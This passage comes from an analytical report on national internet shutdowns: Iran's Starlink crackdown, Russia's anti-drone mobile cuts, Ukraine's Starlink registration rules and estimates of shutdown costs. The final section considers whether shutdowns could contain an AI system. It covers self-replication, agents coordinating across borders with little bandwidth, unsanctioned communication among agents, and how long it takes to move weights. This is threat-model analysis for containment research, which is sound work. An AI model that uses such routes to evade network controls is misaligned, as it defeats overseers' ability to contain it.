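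Police and prosecutors could do more lasting damage than jamming. Kanchwala's *Iran Calls Starlink A ‘Tool Of War’* reports that having or using a terminal can bring six months to two years in prison, and importing or distributing terminals up to five years. The death penalty is possible if a court links the offence to espionage or national security. In Iran International's *Iranian Basij commander says Starlink use detectable, increased seizures*, a local commander in Tehran province said his forces could find terminals even in basements and remote villas. He gave no numbers and had an obvious interest in frightening owners. Smuggling got harder during the war, and the price of some terminals doubled to about $4,000.

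More people probably used messaging services whose traffic stayed inside Iran. The encrypted messaging app DeltaChat ran on servers inside the country and had around a million active accounts in early March, by Filterwatch's unverified estimate. Its users could exchange messages and videos with each other, but not with anyone abroad. This helped people organise and find relatives, but it worked only while the domestic network stayed up.

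Bluetooth apps could work without any network. An Iranian version of the messaging app Bitchat, called Noghteha, had more than 72,000 downloads between 8 and 10 January. Researchers had found serious security flaws in Bitchat, and outsiders can't inspect Noghteha's code. Downloads are weak evidence of how many people managed to exchange messages with it.

### The threat to cut the electricity

The government began reopening the foreign internet on 26 May. Filterwatch's *Network Monitoring May 2026* (2026) found that TIC had opened its gateways but limited how much data could pass through them. Nearly two weeks after the reopening began, traffic was still below its level before 8 January, according to Filterwatch's *Network Monitoring June 2026* (2026). In October a government spokesman acknowledged that the authorities were deliberately slowing the internet because of the war and the risk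 of cyberattacks, Radio Farda's *رئیس مرکز ملی فضای مجازی مدعی شد سامانه‌هایی برای مقابله با استارلینک* reports.

Officials have made conflicting statements about future shutdowns. On 17 June Mohammad Hatamizadeh, a deputy at the communications ministry, said there would be no more, even in a crisis, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iranian communications official says internet blackouts are over* (2026). On 30 September the deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, reportedly said that if Starlink became widespread, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the country's electricity instead.

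Digital Impact Lab found Hakami's statement in several posts on X the next day, including posts from the Persian services of Voice of America and The Epoch Times. The posts are second-hand but agree on the main point. Hakami also reportedly called the spread of Starlink "the final nail in the coffin" of the Islamic Republic's governance.

He describes the problem correctly, since a Starlink terminal bypasses TIC's equipment, but cutting the electricity is a far worse solution. It would also stop hospitals, banks, water pumps and the domestic network that Iran built to make shutdowns bearable. Anyone with a battery or generator could still keep a terminal running, as Myanmar's scam compounds did.

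Digital Impact Lab thinks Hakami mainly wanted to discourage people from buying terminals. No other official repeated the threat in the posts the lab reviewed.

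## Russia and Ukraine, 2025 and 2026: connections cut to stop drones

Since May 2025, Russian authorities have cut mobile internet in towns and regions across the country, saying they need to stop Ukrainian drones. In early 2026, Ukraine faced a similar problem with Russian drones that carried Starlink terminals, and SpaceX disconnected every terminal in Ukraine that the government had not registered. The stated target in both countries is a machine that uses a network, so these cuts are a closer parallel to disconnecting AI than cuts aimed at protesters are, although a person is often flying the drone.

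### How a drone uses a phone network

Most military drones in this war don't use mobile networks. Meduza (2025) explains that operators fly almost all battlefield drones by two-way radio or fibre-optic cable. Long-range drones mostly steer themselves to fixed coordinates. An inertial system tracks the drone's movements and is immune to jamming, but its errors build up. The drone corrects them with satellite navigation, which the other side can jam or fake.

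Some drones also carry a modem and a SIM card, and connect to mobile masts like a phone. In theory, such a drone could estimate its position from the masts when satellite navigation fails. Meduza thinks the modems mainly send flight data back to command, which could help planners route later drones around jamming and air defences. A modem can also carry video and commands, so a pilot can fly the drone from far beyond radio range. The pilot can't hit moving targets because the video lags too much, but can still hit parked aircraft.

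On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with more than a hundred small drones controlled over mobile data. The pilots were in Ukraine, thousands of kilometres from some of the bases, and an open-source autopilot called ArduPilot helped them cope with the signal delay. Analysts working from public evidence concluded that the drones hit more than 20 aircraft, according to The Insider's *Russia shut down mobile internet 200 times in May and June*. Cutting mobile data around the bases would probably have foiled the attack if Russia had known about it in advance.

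### About two thousand shutdowns a month

The best counts come from Na Svyazi ("In Touch"), a Russian project that collects complaints from users. According to Meduza's *Mapping Russia’s Internet blackouts* (2025), the project runs technical checks on each complaint and confirms that more than one mobile operator is affected, to exclude ordinary faults. The monthly figures below come from Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) and The New Times. The last row is the total of 11,903 for May to 29 December, from Kohanets's *Russia Recorded Nearly 12,000 Internet Shutdowns Since May 2025*, minus those monthly figures.

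| Period in 2025 | Shutdowns |
|---|---:|
| January to April | 10 |
| May | 69 |
| June | 662 |
| July | 2,099 |
| August | 2,129 |
| September to 29 December | 6,944 (about 1,700 a month) |

Access Now's worldwide total of 313 shutdowns for the same year leaves out most of these. The group was still verifying reports of hundreds to thousands of Russian disruptions when it published that figure in March 2026.

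Meduza's *Russia saw record 2,099 mobile Internet shutdowns in July* (2025) notes that most of the cuts were partial, with mobile internet down in one part of a city and working in another. Their typical length is hard to establish. The research group Top10VPN put Russia's outages in 2025 at 37,166 hours, according to The Moscow Times (2026). That is about three hours for each shutdown on Na Svyazi's list, but the two groups probably counted different things. Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, went several days without any mobile internet, and according to Goble (2026), shutdowns affected the city of Nizhny Novgorod on 202 days of the year. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that Ulyanovsk region and occupied Crimea have restricted mobile internet "until the end of the war", though the Ulyanovsk authorities say they do so only near critical infrastructure.

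In March 2026 the cuts reached the centre of Moscow. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that mobile internet there failed on 5 March and returned around 24 March, with service varying from street to street. Three operators blamed "external restrictions", and industry sources told the newspaper Kommersant that the authorities had instructed the operators to limit service.

The restrictions have continued through the year, and 59 regions reported them on 21 September. CNews' *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026) attributes a fall in mobile traffic of as much as 40% in some regions in the first half of 2026 to the constant blocking. *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the government announced three days of possible disruption in central Moscow from 27 October, when foreign leaders were arriving for two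 summits. On 23 November, people in Moscow and St Petersburg lost mobile and home internet for part of the day. Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026) says the cause was unknown, so that outage may not have been a shutdown.

### The approved services

The digital ministry published its first allowlist in September 2025. It included government sites, state media and Russian social networks, and later versions added banks, taxis and online shops. Every service on the list has its infrastructure in Russia and must by law share information with state agencies.

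*How Far Will the Kremlin Take Its Internet Crackdown?* (Kolomychenko, 2025) found that the allowlist was working in only 57 of Russia's more than 80 regions by December 2025, probably because some operators had not installed the deep packet inspection equipment it requires. Companies had no official way to apply for a place on the list. CNews reports that the ministry was still drafting a single set of rules in October 2026.

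Notifications from the emergency ministry's app and the state-backed messaging app Max may not arrive even though both apps are on the allowlist, because they pass through Google servers that aren't. Kolomychenko doubts that Russia could use an allowlist all the time, because the country has more than six million companies and sole traders, and many of their websites depend on foreign hosting and software updates.

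### Blocking SIM cards that have just arrived

In October 2025 Russian operators began blocking mobile data for 24 hours on any foreign SIM card that connected to a Russian network. According to The Record, the ministry wanted to base the length of the block on how long a drone flies after crossing the border. A drone would then crash or reach its target before its SIM card worked, while a tourist would only have to wait a day.

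An industry source told Kommersant that only one of the four big mobile operators, T2, could lift the block after 24 hours, and that the others left visitors without data for their whole stay. Meduza's *No SIM city* (2025) adds that the timer restarted whenever a phone switched networks, which roaming phones do often.

From 10 November the rule also covered Russian SIM cards that had been abroad or offline for more than 72 hours. Their owners could lift the block early by solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from machines. Meduza's analysts pointed out that this was easy to get round by buying Russian SIM cards and unblocking them before putting them in drones. A CAPTCHA would also fail to keep out an AI system that could solve it or pay someone to solve it.

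The Russian government now plans to check the device as well as the SIM card. Every phone or modem has a 15-digit identification number called an IMEI. From 2027, operators will link these numbers to subscribers, and from 2028 they will refuse any device that isn't in a state database, according to a Ukrainian government centre cited in Ukrinform's *Russia introduces total control over all mobile phones*. Militarnyi's *Russia to Register Mobile Phones to Counter Drones* reports that a Russian deputy minister said the database would let the state tell an ordinary phone from a device in a drone. That would fail if someone put a registered phone in a drone or copied its number. The ministry evidently knows that IMEIs can be changed, because it has also drafted a ban on changing them.

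### Whether the cuts stopped drones

No one has published a good measurement of how well cutting mobile data stops drones. A proper test would compare similar drones flying into areas with and without mobile data, and the armies are unlikely to publish the records needed.

Officials say the cuts work. One regional official told The Insider that they were a "fairly effective" defence and lasted only as long as an attack. Sergei Tovkach, who runs a Russian drone company, said Ukrainian drones had "stopped hitting their targets". Ukrainian figures contradict this. The monitoring project Oko Hora counted 11 successful strikes in April 2025 and 21 in May, and military reports listed at least 15 in the first 18 days of June. But cuts were still fairly rare in May, so these figures don't show that the cuts were useless.

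The Insider and Na Svyazi compared 200 shutdowns between 1 May and 18 June 2025 with 263 confirmed drone attacks. Only 78 of the shutdowns, or 39%, coincided with an attack, and 26 of the affected regions had no reported drone activity. This tests how well the authorities chose the time and place of shutdowns, but doesn't show how a shutdown affected a drone that was there. Some of the other 122 shutdowns may have been precautions or responses to unreported attacks. Still, the distribution of shutdowns is odd. Omsk, more than 2,500 kilometres from Ukraine, was among the regions with the most days of shutdowns in May and June, while Belgorod, on the border, had far fewer than neighbouring Kursk.

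Attacks have since increased. *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes Sarkis Darbinyan, a Russian digital rights lawyer, as saying that the cuts certainly reduce attacks to some extent but are "not a panacea". He gave no figures, and the increase could simply mean that Ukraine has more drones.

Most long-range drones can reach a fixed target without a mobile link, so cutting mobile internet can't do much to stop them. Others use satellite links instead. Kuragina (2026), in *Tethered to Starlink*, reports that since spring 2026 Ukrainian drones using SpaceX's satellites have hit moving targets dozens or hundreds of kilometres behind the front. Russia's cuts probably make another attack like Operation Spiderweb harder but do little against other drone attacks.

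Shutdowns can also make an attack deadlier. When drones hit a plant in Izhevsk in 2025, killing three people and injuring 35, no siren had sounded and residents couldn't load warnings on Telegram. Na Svyazi argued that the victims could have escaped if someone had warned them in time.

### The political uses

Human Rights Watch calls public safety a pretext for the cuts. Some evidence supports this. The allowlist favours Max over Telegram, which the state wants to replace, and in March 2026 officials in 40 cities refused permission for protests against the shutdowns, giving reasons that included snow and tree inspections. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, argued that month that the security services' priority was to protect the regime. It also reported that businesses and the government's economic officials were worried about the damage.

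The drone threat was real, and shutdowns rose almost tenfold in the month of Ukraine's Spiderweb drone attack. Fear of another such attack probably explains the first surge better than a plan for censorship does. Russian internet freedom advocates suggest that some regional officials also cut the internet to show the Kremlin they were doing something. Once the equipment and the allowlist existed, the government could use them for other purposes and had little reason to give them up.

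### Ukraine's list of Starlink terminals

Russian troops had long used smuggled Starlink terminals for communications at the front, and in late 2025 they began fitting them to drones in larger numbers. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, had an average range of 30 kilometres, but with a terminal on board its pilots could hit vehicles on a highway up to 100 kilometres behind the front. In January 2026 a faster drone fitted with Starlink, the BM-35, reached Kyiv. Conventional jamming had little effect on these drones, and their pilots could see and steer in real time.

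Ukraine asked SpaceX for help at the end of January. Under the first measure, Starlink terminals would stop working above a preliminary speed limit of about 75 kilometres an hour, according to a Ukrainian military outlet cited by The Record. A BM-35 drone flies at 150 to 200 kilometres an hour. The measure needed no list of terminals, because the network could identify a suspect terminal by its speed.

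SpaceX began restricting Starlink terminals on 1 February. The next day the Ukrainian government announced that only registered terminals would work in the country, and on 5 February the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that the first batch of registered terminals was working and the Russian ones were blocked. The operation took about a week, whereas SpaceX disabled the terminals at Myanmar's scam compounds only after eight months. Ukraine's government wanted the Russian terminals cut off and had a working relationship with the company.

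Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Countering russian drones* sets out the registration procedure. Military units register through their own secure system and companies through a government website. Civilians must go to an office with an identity document and their tax number, and anyone with more than one terminal must bring them all. Even approved terminals work only when stationary or moving slowly, so they wouldn't work on a fast drone.

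The rule disconnected lawful users at first. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence told owners that the list then covered only terminals submitted by the end of 3 February, and people who had applied a day later were still offline.

### What changed at the front

CEPA, a research institute in Washington, notes that Cloudflare's data showed a drop in Starlink activity after the restrictions. The military effect is less certain because most reports come from Ukrainian officers. One near Huliaipole said the Russians had been "slowed down for at least a month", while another at Vovchansk saw no major change. The Institute for the Study of War noticed that Rubikon, Russia's leading drone unit, stopped giving detailed locations for its strikes after 4 February. That suggests the unit was losing range, though it could have had other reasons for keeping locations secret.

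Russian forces turned to alternatives. They rushed dishes for Russia's own Yamal and Express satellites to the front, but these dishes have to point in a fixed direction and are easier to spot and attack. They also used more fibre-optic drones and set up chains of modems and relay stations. Some drones carried mesh modems to relay each other's signals to the pilot. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence adviser, put the range of this method at up to 600 kilometres, but it takes many drones in the air at once. A military spokesman reported fewer drone strikes and more glide bombs in southern Ukraine.

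The Russians also tried to get terminals onto the list. Ukrainian officials said Russians were bribing people to register terminals and had threatened the families of prisoners of war to make them register some too. RFE/RL's *Russia's Starlink Setback* could not verify the claim about the families. If it is true, the attackers found it easier to coerce people with valid identities than to defeat the technology.

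In February a Ukrainian commander expected the search for a replacement to take about six months. By November Russia was developing its own satellite network and AI-guided drones that find targets without satellite navigation, according to *Russia Is Reshaping Air Warfare With AI Drones That Hunt Without GPS*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. Cutting connections would not stop a drone that can find its target on its own.

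### Cutting an area or cutting unregistered devices

Russia's mobile shutdowns disconnect everyone in an area, while Ukraine's rule disconnects every unregistered Starlink terminal in the country. The authorities can shut down an area without knowing which device is dangerous. This works even against a drone with a valid SIM card, provided the drone depends on the area's mobile masts, but residents lose service too.

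A registration rule leaves lawful users connected once they are on the list, so it can stay in force for years. The operator must be able to recognise each device and refuse it service. SpaceX could do this for all of Ukraine, where Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* estimates that the Ukrainian side had only about 30,000 terminals in use. Russia has several mobile operators and far more phones to register. Like Manipur's allowlist and Iran's white SIM cards, the rule permits anyone with an approved connection to stay online, which would include an AI system running on a legitimate customer's servers.

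Ukraine doesn't control its own access to Starlink, either. On the night of 14 October 2026, SpaceX restricted Ukrainian military accounts without warning at the White House's request, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, lost their connections above 160 kilometres an hour, and several operations failed. The Moscow Times' *Starlink Functionality Restored Fully for Ukrainian Military, Source Says* (2026) reports that, according to a source in Ukraine's defence ministry, service was fully restored the next day. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports instead that the limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour that day and didn't rise again until the 16th.

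## What shutdowns cost

Most estimates of a shutdown's cost are the country's daily output multiplied by the share that depends on the internet and by the fraction of that share that stops. ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) gives a simple version by the fact-checking group Factnameh. Iran produces about $371 billion a year, or $1.016 billion a day. A deputy communications minister put the digital economy at about 4% of output, so a day offline costs about $40.6 million if the whole digital economy stops.

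Only the first of these numbers is well measured. Iran International puts the digital share at 5% to 6%, which would raise the daily loss to between $51 million and $61 million. The share also mostly measures firms that sell digital products rather than firms that need the internet, so it hardly counts a factory that takes its orders by email but fully counts a software company that could work offline for a day. Factnameh assumed that the entire digital economy stops during a shutdown, although Iran's domestic network kept many banks and shops running in the spring.

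The deputy minister also said that the digital share had fallen from 4.72% to 4%. He gave no reason, but if earlier shutdowns caused some of the decline, the damage they did lowers this formula's cost estimate for each new shutdown.

### How the main methods differ

The OECD estimated that Egypt's 2011 shutdown cost about $18 million a day, or at least $90 million over five days, according to its note as reposted in Werthein's *The economic impact of shutting down Internet and mobile phone services* (2011). The estimate counts only the revenue that telecom and internet companies lost, and CIPESA's *OECD estimates economic impact of shutting down internet and mobile phone services* (2011) points out that this leaves out e-commerce, tourism and call centres.

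Counting only telecom companies' losses can miss much of what a shutdown costs. In Kashmir, the chamber of commerce put those losses at $480,000 to $600,000 a day, according to the Internet Society's *How India's internet shutdowns are disrupting its economy*. The chamber's figure for all businesses, 178.78 billion rupees over five months, is roughly $17 million a day. Some of that presumably came from the departure of tourists and the loss of telephones, but telecom losses were only about 3% of the total.

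Many later estimates use the formula from West (2016), *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, published by the Brookings Institution. West multiplied a country's economic output by the length of the shutdown and the digital share of the economy, and adjusted for the number of people affected if the shutdown was regional or only mobile. He then applied a multiplier from research that found each internet job supports about 1.54 others, so his totals for a national shutdown are 2.54 times the direct loss. The $2.4 billion covers 81 shutdowns in 19 countries over one year.

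West called his figures conservative because they omit losses in tax revenue, worker productivity, and investor and customer confidence. They could also be too high. The multiplier describes jobs that the internet industry supports in normal times, and some of those workers, such as an internet company's accountant, don't stop working as soon as the company goes offline. He also doesn't deduct purchases that customers only postpone.

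NetBlocks turned this formula, and a similar one for African countries, into an online calculator called the *Cost of Shutdown Tool* (COST). Anyone can enter a country and a duration. NetBlocks describes the results as "rough estimates", and the latest update it lists uses data for 2020.

The consultancy Deloitte used a different method in *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), a report for Facebook, whose services governments often block. Deloitte started from studies of how much economic growth rises when people use more mobile data, then calculated the loss if that use stopped. It estimated that a day offline costs $23.6 million per 10 million people in a highly connected country, $6.6 million in a moderately connected one and $0.6 million in a poorly connected one. In the report's three example countries, the loss is between 0.4% and 1.9% of the day's output,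 whereas West's formula gives 12.7% for a country with a digital share of 5%.

Deloitte warned that its figures may be too high for very short shutdowns, because the growth studies cover longer periods. It also warned that long or repeated shutdowns probably cost much more.

The research institute ICRIER estimated how India's economic output varies with internet use and applied the result to each shutdown there between 2012 and 2017. Its report, *The Anatomy of an Internet Blackout* (Kathuria, Kedia and colleagues, 2018), put the cost at $3.04 billion for 16,315 hours, or about $4.5 million for every 24 hours. The total includes only complete cuts of mobile or fixed internet, as Scroll.in's *India lost over Rs 20,000 crore due to internet shutdowns* notes, so it excludes any losses from throttling and blocked sites.

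Brink News' *The Costs of Rising Internet Shutdowns in India* puts the cost at $2.37 billion for mobile shutdowns and $678 million for 3,700 hours in which fixed lines were off too. The cost per hour is almost the same, at about $188,000 and $183,000. Cutting fixed lines as well may still add to the cost, since the two kinds of shutdown didn't necessarily happen in the same places. Almost half of all the shutdown hours were in Jammu and Kashmir, according to IndiaSpend's *Internet Shutdowns Over 6 Years Cost India 1.2 Times Budget*. The average daily cost in these data is therefore a poor guide to what a day offline would cost in Mumbai.

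The Internet Society's NetLoss calculator is based on a statistical comparison of countries over time. *Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024) used unrest, elections and past shutdowns to predict when shutdowns would happen and how long they would last, then tested whether the predicted shutdowns were associated with lower output in 92 countries. It estimated the cost of a one-day shutdown in India at $68 million, while COST's estimate was $1.43 billion, 21 times as much.

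The lower figure isn't necessarily the better one. Tagat and colleagues say they found correlations and can't show cause. Riots lead to shutdowns but also close shops directly, so the estimate may include losses that the riots caused. The link with output was no longer statistically significant once they added data on Covid cases. An appendix also puts the cost of one extra day of shutdown in India at $8 billion, probably because of a units error. The text gives the effect as 0.003 percentage points, but the appendix seems to use 0.3 percent, which is a hundred times as large.

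Another odd feature of the current version of NetLoss is that it multiplies the loss by the share of that year's shutdowns that were of the same type (Internet Society, 2025). In the worked example, which assumes that only 35% of the year's shutdowns were national or regional, this step reduces the estimated cost of a ten-day total shutdown in India from $237 million to $83 million. If the government had also blocked more apps that year, the estimate would be lower still, even though the blackout's actual cost would be the same.

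### Iran's competing figures

On 26 January 2026, after the first of that year's two shutdowns, Iran's communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, put the loss at 50 trillion rials a day, a tenth of it from the core of the digital economy. The dollar value depends on the exchange rate. *Iran tallies financial toll of widespread internet blackouts* (Baghishov, 2026) converts the daily loss to about $50 million, while CE Report's *Iran's economy faces massive losses amid prolonged internet shutdown* gives $34.5 million. ASL19's exchange rates give $38 million at the official rate and $32 million at the free-market rate. At 1.4 million rials to the dollar, which is between those two rates, the loss is $35.7 million a day.

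The ministry didn't explain its calculation. After the war of June 2025, Hashemi had said that every two days of conflict cost the digital economy 10 trillion rials, according to Iran International. That is 5 trillion a day, the same as his January figure for the core of the digital economy. The two shutdowns were quite different, so the figure looks more like a rule of thumb than a measurement.

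Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce gave higher figures in April. He put direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day and total losses, including indirect ones, at $70 million to $80 million. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that he estimated indirect losses at twice the direct ones, but in remarks quoted by ASL19, he said they were about the same.

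Other industry estimates were lower than the minister's. The head of an IT professionals' organisation estimated direct losses of $20.6 million a day in January. In Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock*, an official of the ICT guild put the wartime loss at $10 million to $15 million a day and said this came to nearly $1 billion. At that daily rate, the loss over the 50 days he was describing would be at most $750 million.

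There seems to be no official total for the 88-day shutdown. In April the minister put the cost at about $1.5 billion since the start of the war, or more than $35 million a day. In August he said only that the wartime restrictions had caused direct losses and reduced revenue, according to a headline from MTV Lebanon. The Iranian totals below assume the daily figures held for all 88 days.

The figures for Myanmar and Russia come from Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, which relies on COST. Top10VPN reviews VPNs and campaigns against shutdowns. Tagat and colleagues attribute the same $2.8 billion figure for Myanmar to the World Bank, so both figures probably come from a single estimate.

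| Shutdown | Total | Per day | Source | Method |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | At least $90 million | $18 million | OECD | Lost telecom and internet revenue |
| India, 2012 to 2017 | $3.04 billion | $4.5 million per 24 hours of shutdown | Kathuria and colleagues | Effect of internet use on output |
| Kashmir, first five months from August 2019 | About $2.5 billion | About $17 million | Kashmir's chamber of commerce | Losses of all businesses |
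| Myanmar, 2021 | $2.8 billion | $8.4 million from February | Top10VPN | COST |
| Iran, spring 2026 | $3.1 billion | $35 million | Communications minister, in Iran International | Not published |
| Iran, spring 2026 | $6.2 billion to $7 billion | $70 million to $80 million | Kolahi, in ASL19 | Direct losses, plus about as much again |
| Russia, 2025 | $11.9 billion | $33 million, averaged over the year | Top10VPN | COST, plus a rough sum for slowed websites |

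Russia's total includes $3.73 billion for a measure that let only the first 16 kilobytes of many foreign websites load. Without it, the total is about $8.2 billion. The methods differ so much that the table can't show which country suffered most.

### Jobs, closed firms and safety

A national total doesn't show who lost the money. Kathuria and colleagues' field research found that online sellers and freelancers were among the worst affected. These people often have little to live on when orders stop. The Internet Society reports that the Kashmir shutdown left 500,000 people unemployed, but it is hard to separate the shutdown's effect from that of the rest of the crackdown.

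Tagat and colleagues linked a shutdown to a rise of about 2.2 percentage points in unemployment, mostly among men. This is also a correlation and shares the model's weaknesses. In a survey they cite for the World Bank's estimate, more than a third of companies in Myanmar said limited internet access had severely constrained their operations. This is more direct evidence than a formula because the companies were describing their own difficulties, but a survey can't reach companies that have closed.

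In Iran, Hashemi said that employment in the digital economy fell by 30% during the war of June 2025, when air strikes were also keeping people from work. Ehsan Chitsaz, the deputy minister who gave the 4% share, said in Iran Daily's *Deputy minister* that businesses need five or six months after service returns to recover their earlier revenue. Firms with little cash were already cutting staff. The formulas cover only the shutdown itself, so they leave out losses during the recovery.

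Evidence about health care and aid consists mostly of individual cases. Human Rights Watch argues that Indians increasingly need the internet for social security, food, health and education as the government moves its programmes online. No method of estimating the cost of shutdowns counts the people in Izhevsk or Kani township who might have survived if a warning had reached them. Their deaths barely change a country's output, so even a perfect estimate of lost output would leave out some of the worst harm.

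### One day offline in the United States

The simple formula can be applied to the United States, which produces roughly $32 trillion a year, or $88 billion a day. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, the federal agency that measures output, put the digital economy at 10% of the total in 2022. If the entire digital economy stopped, the loss would be about $8.8 billion a day, or $61 billion a week. West's multiplier would raise this to $22 billion a day, or $156 billion a week. His 2016 estimate was $54.1 billion a week, based on a smaller economy and a digital share of 6%.

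Other methods give very different estimates. If the United States lost 1.9% of its daily output, as in Deloitte's most connected example, the cost would be $1.7 billion a day. The coefficient in NetLoss's worked example gives about $75 million, which is hard to believe when so many payments and deliveries depend on the network. The highest estimate is almost 300 times the lowest. Even the highest could be too low, because hospitals, airlines and supermarkets are mostly outside the digital economy but need the internet to operate normally.

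Under all these methods, a week offline costs seven times as much as a day. The real loss probably grows faster. On the first day, customers can postpone a purchase and staff can do other work. Deloitte notes that the longer a disruption lasts, the less businesses can delay without losing money. After some weeks firms run out of cash, and some never reopen. The OECD also warned that Egypt would find it harder to attract foreign companies afterwards, according to AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011). But people adapt, for instance by going back to cash and telephones, so the daily loss may eventually level off.

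The loss probably also grows faster than the area affected. When one district goes offline, its businesses' customers can buy from suppliers elsewhere, so other districts gain much of what it loses. In a national shutdown, the other suppliers in the country are offline too. Failures also spread along supply chains. Deloitte gives the example of two General Motors parts plants whose stoppage shut down more than 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants. That stoppage had nothing to do with the internet, but a plant that can't receive orders could have the same effect.

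### Whether the cost deters governments

Governments have often accepted these losses for months. India kept Kashmir offline for 213 days, and Iran blocked the foreign internet for 88 days during a war that was already ruining its economy. At the minister's estimate of daily losses, the Iranian shutdown cost about 0.8% of a year's output. A government that fears for its survival may well think that loss worth accepting, especially as businesses and workers bear most of it.

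The University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* argues that cost limits how long Iran can keep the internet shut down, because the state itself needs a large, partly private technology sector. Six weeks into the 2022 protests, the head of the mobile operator RighTel complained in an open letter that the restrictions were crippling his business. Iran's experience in the spring of 2026 suggests that a state can go at least several months before reaching any such limit if much of its economy can run on a domestic network.

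Cost has had a clearer effect on who stays online. Iran's "Pro Internet" plan, meant to keep companies connected through the next disruption, came out of meetings between digital business groups and senior officials after the January shutdown, according to a report by Digiato that ASL19 cites. In April, six weeks into the wartime shutdown, the Chamber of Commerce confirmed that 91,000 holders of commercial cards would be invited to register, and the volume of approved traffic slowly rose. A government trying to isolate software would have up to 91,000 more connections to watch under a similar exemption.

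Myanmar's fixed lines and Iran's business plan are hard to explain without economic pressure, though exemptions can also have other motives, as with Iran's state media and the connections its operators sold. Both governments shut down the internet despite the cost, then eased the shutdown to reduce that cost.

This record can't show how often cost has prevented a shutdown, because no count includes governments that considered one and decided against it. West noted in 2016 that most documented shutdowns were in the developing world. Richer countries may have held back because of the expense, or because they had less reason to cut the internet and stronger courts to stop them. None of the governments in the table faced a loss of several billion dollars a day.

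## What losing the internet would do to an AI system

Whether disconnecting an AI system would be worth such a loss depends on what the system uses networks for. It may serve users and operate tools, such as a web browser or another company's booking service. It may exchange messages with other copies of itself or send its weights to new hardware. The chips that run it also exchange data over links inside the data centre. A national shutdown affects these four uses very differently.

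### Why a model keeps running

To run a model, a computer loads the weights into its chips' memory and does calculations with them. The largest models need many chips at once. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each would have to share them. The chips constantly pass intermediate results to each other over cables inside the building. That traffic doesn't go through an internet provider or an international gateway, so withdrawing routes or filtering packets doesn't affect it. Myanmar's army came closest to cutting such links in 2021, when soldiers broke into data centres and cut wires.

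A model in a data centre that has electricity keeps running when the internet fails. It can continue any work whose files and programs are on its own machines. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could copy themselves to other computers, and they note that a finished copy has no external dependencies.

Many AI agents are less self-sufficient than this. An agent consists of a model and a program, called a harness, that passes the model's instructions to tools and returns the results. The harness often runs on a customer's computer while the model runs on its developer's servers, perhaps in another country. The Claude and GPT agents in Air and colleagues' tests worked this way. If a shutdown cuts the link between the two, the agent stops, though the model can keep serving other customers. An open-weight model,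 whose weights anyone can download, can avoid this weakness by running on the same machine as its harness.

Future AI chips might also need an internet connection to keep running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. If chips had to renew this authorisation online, a long shutdown would eventually stop them. It would also stop harmless AI systems in the country that used the same chips.

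### Users, tools and other copies

The effect of a national shutdown depends on whether the AI runs inside or outside the country. When Iran disconnected, Iranians lost ChatGPT, but the model kept running abroad. Such a shutdown might protect a country from a foreign AI, but it can't isolate the AI from the rest of the world.

If the AI is inside the country, a cut at the international gateway separates it from users, tools and copies of itself abroad, but not from the domestic network. In the spring of 2026, an AI system on a server in Tehran could have kept using Iranian banks, shops and messaging apps. To block that access, the government would have had to shut down domestic traffic as well, as it did in January with the operators' help.

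Large AI services like Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres, according to Vox. This probably means mostly that their developers run many separate copies, each in one place. If so, losing one country's data centres would shrink the service without stopping it.

Copies of an AI system can stay in contact if they are on the same side of the border or on the same company network. National shutdowns act on internet providers and gateways, so they would not affect a company's internal network. The evaluation group METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated.

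Copies of an AI system need very little capacity to coordinate across the border. A 500-word message is about 3,000 bytes, or 24,000 bits, and a 56-kilobit telephone line can send it in under half a second. A single line could therefore carry one such message a minute from each of 140 copies. Kashmir's 2G service was more than four times as fast as that line. A shutdown can remove nearly all of a country's foreign capacity and still leave enough for copies to coordinate, if they can reach a surviving connection.

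### How long the weights take to move

Sending a model's weights takes far more capacity than sending messages. A trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers in the weights, take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each is stored in one byte. At 10 gigabits a second, which a server in a data centre might have, the transfer takes about 13 minutes. At 20 megabits a second, roughly what a home or satellite connection might manage for uploads, it takes about 4.6 days. Over a telephone line at 56 kilobits a second, it takes about 4.5 years.

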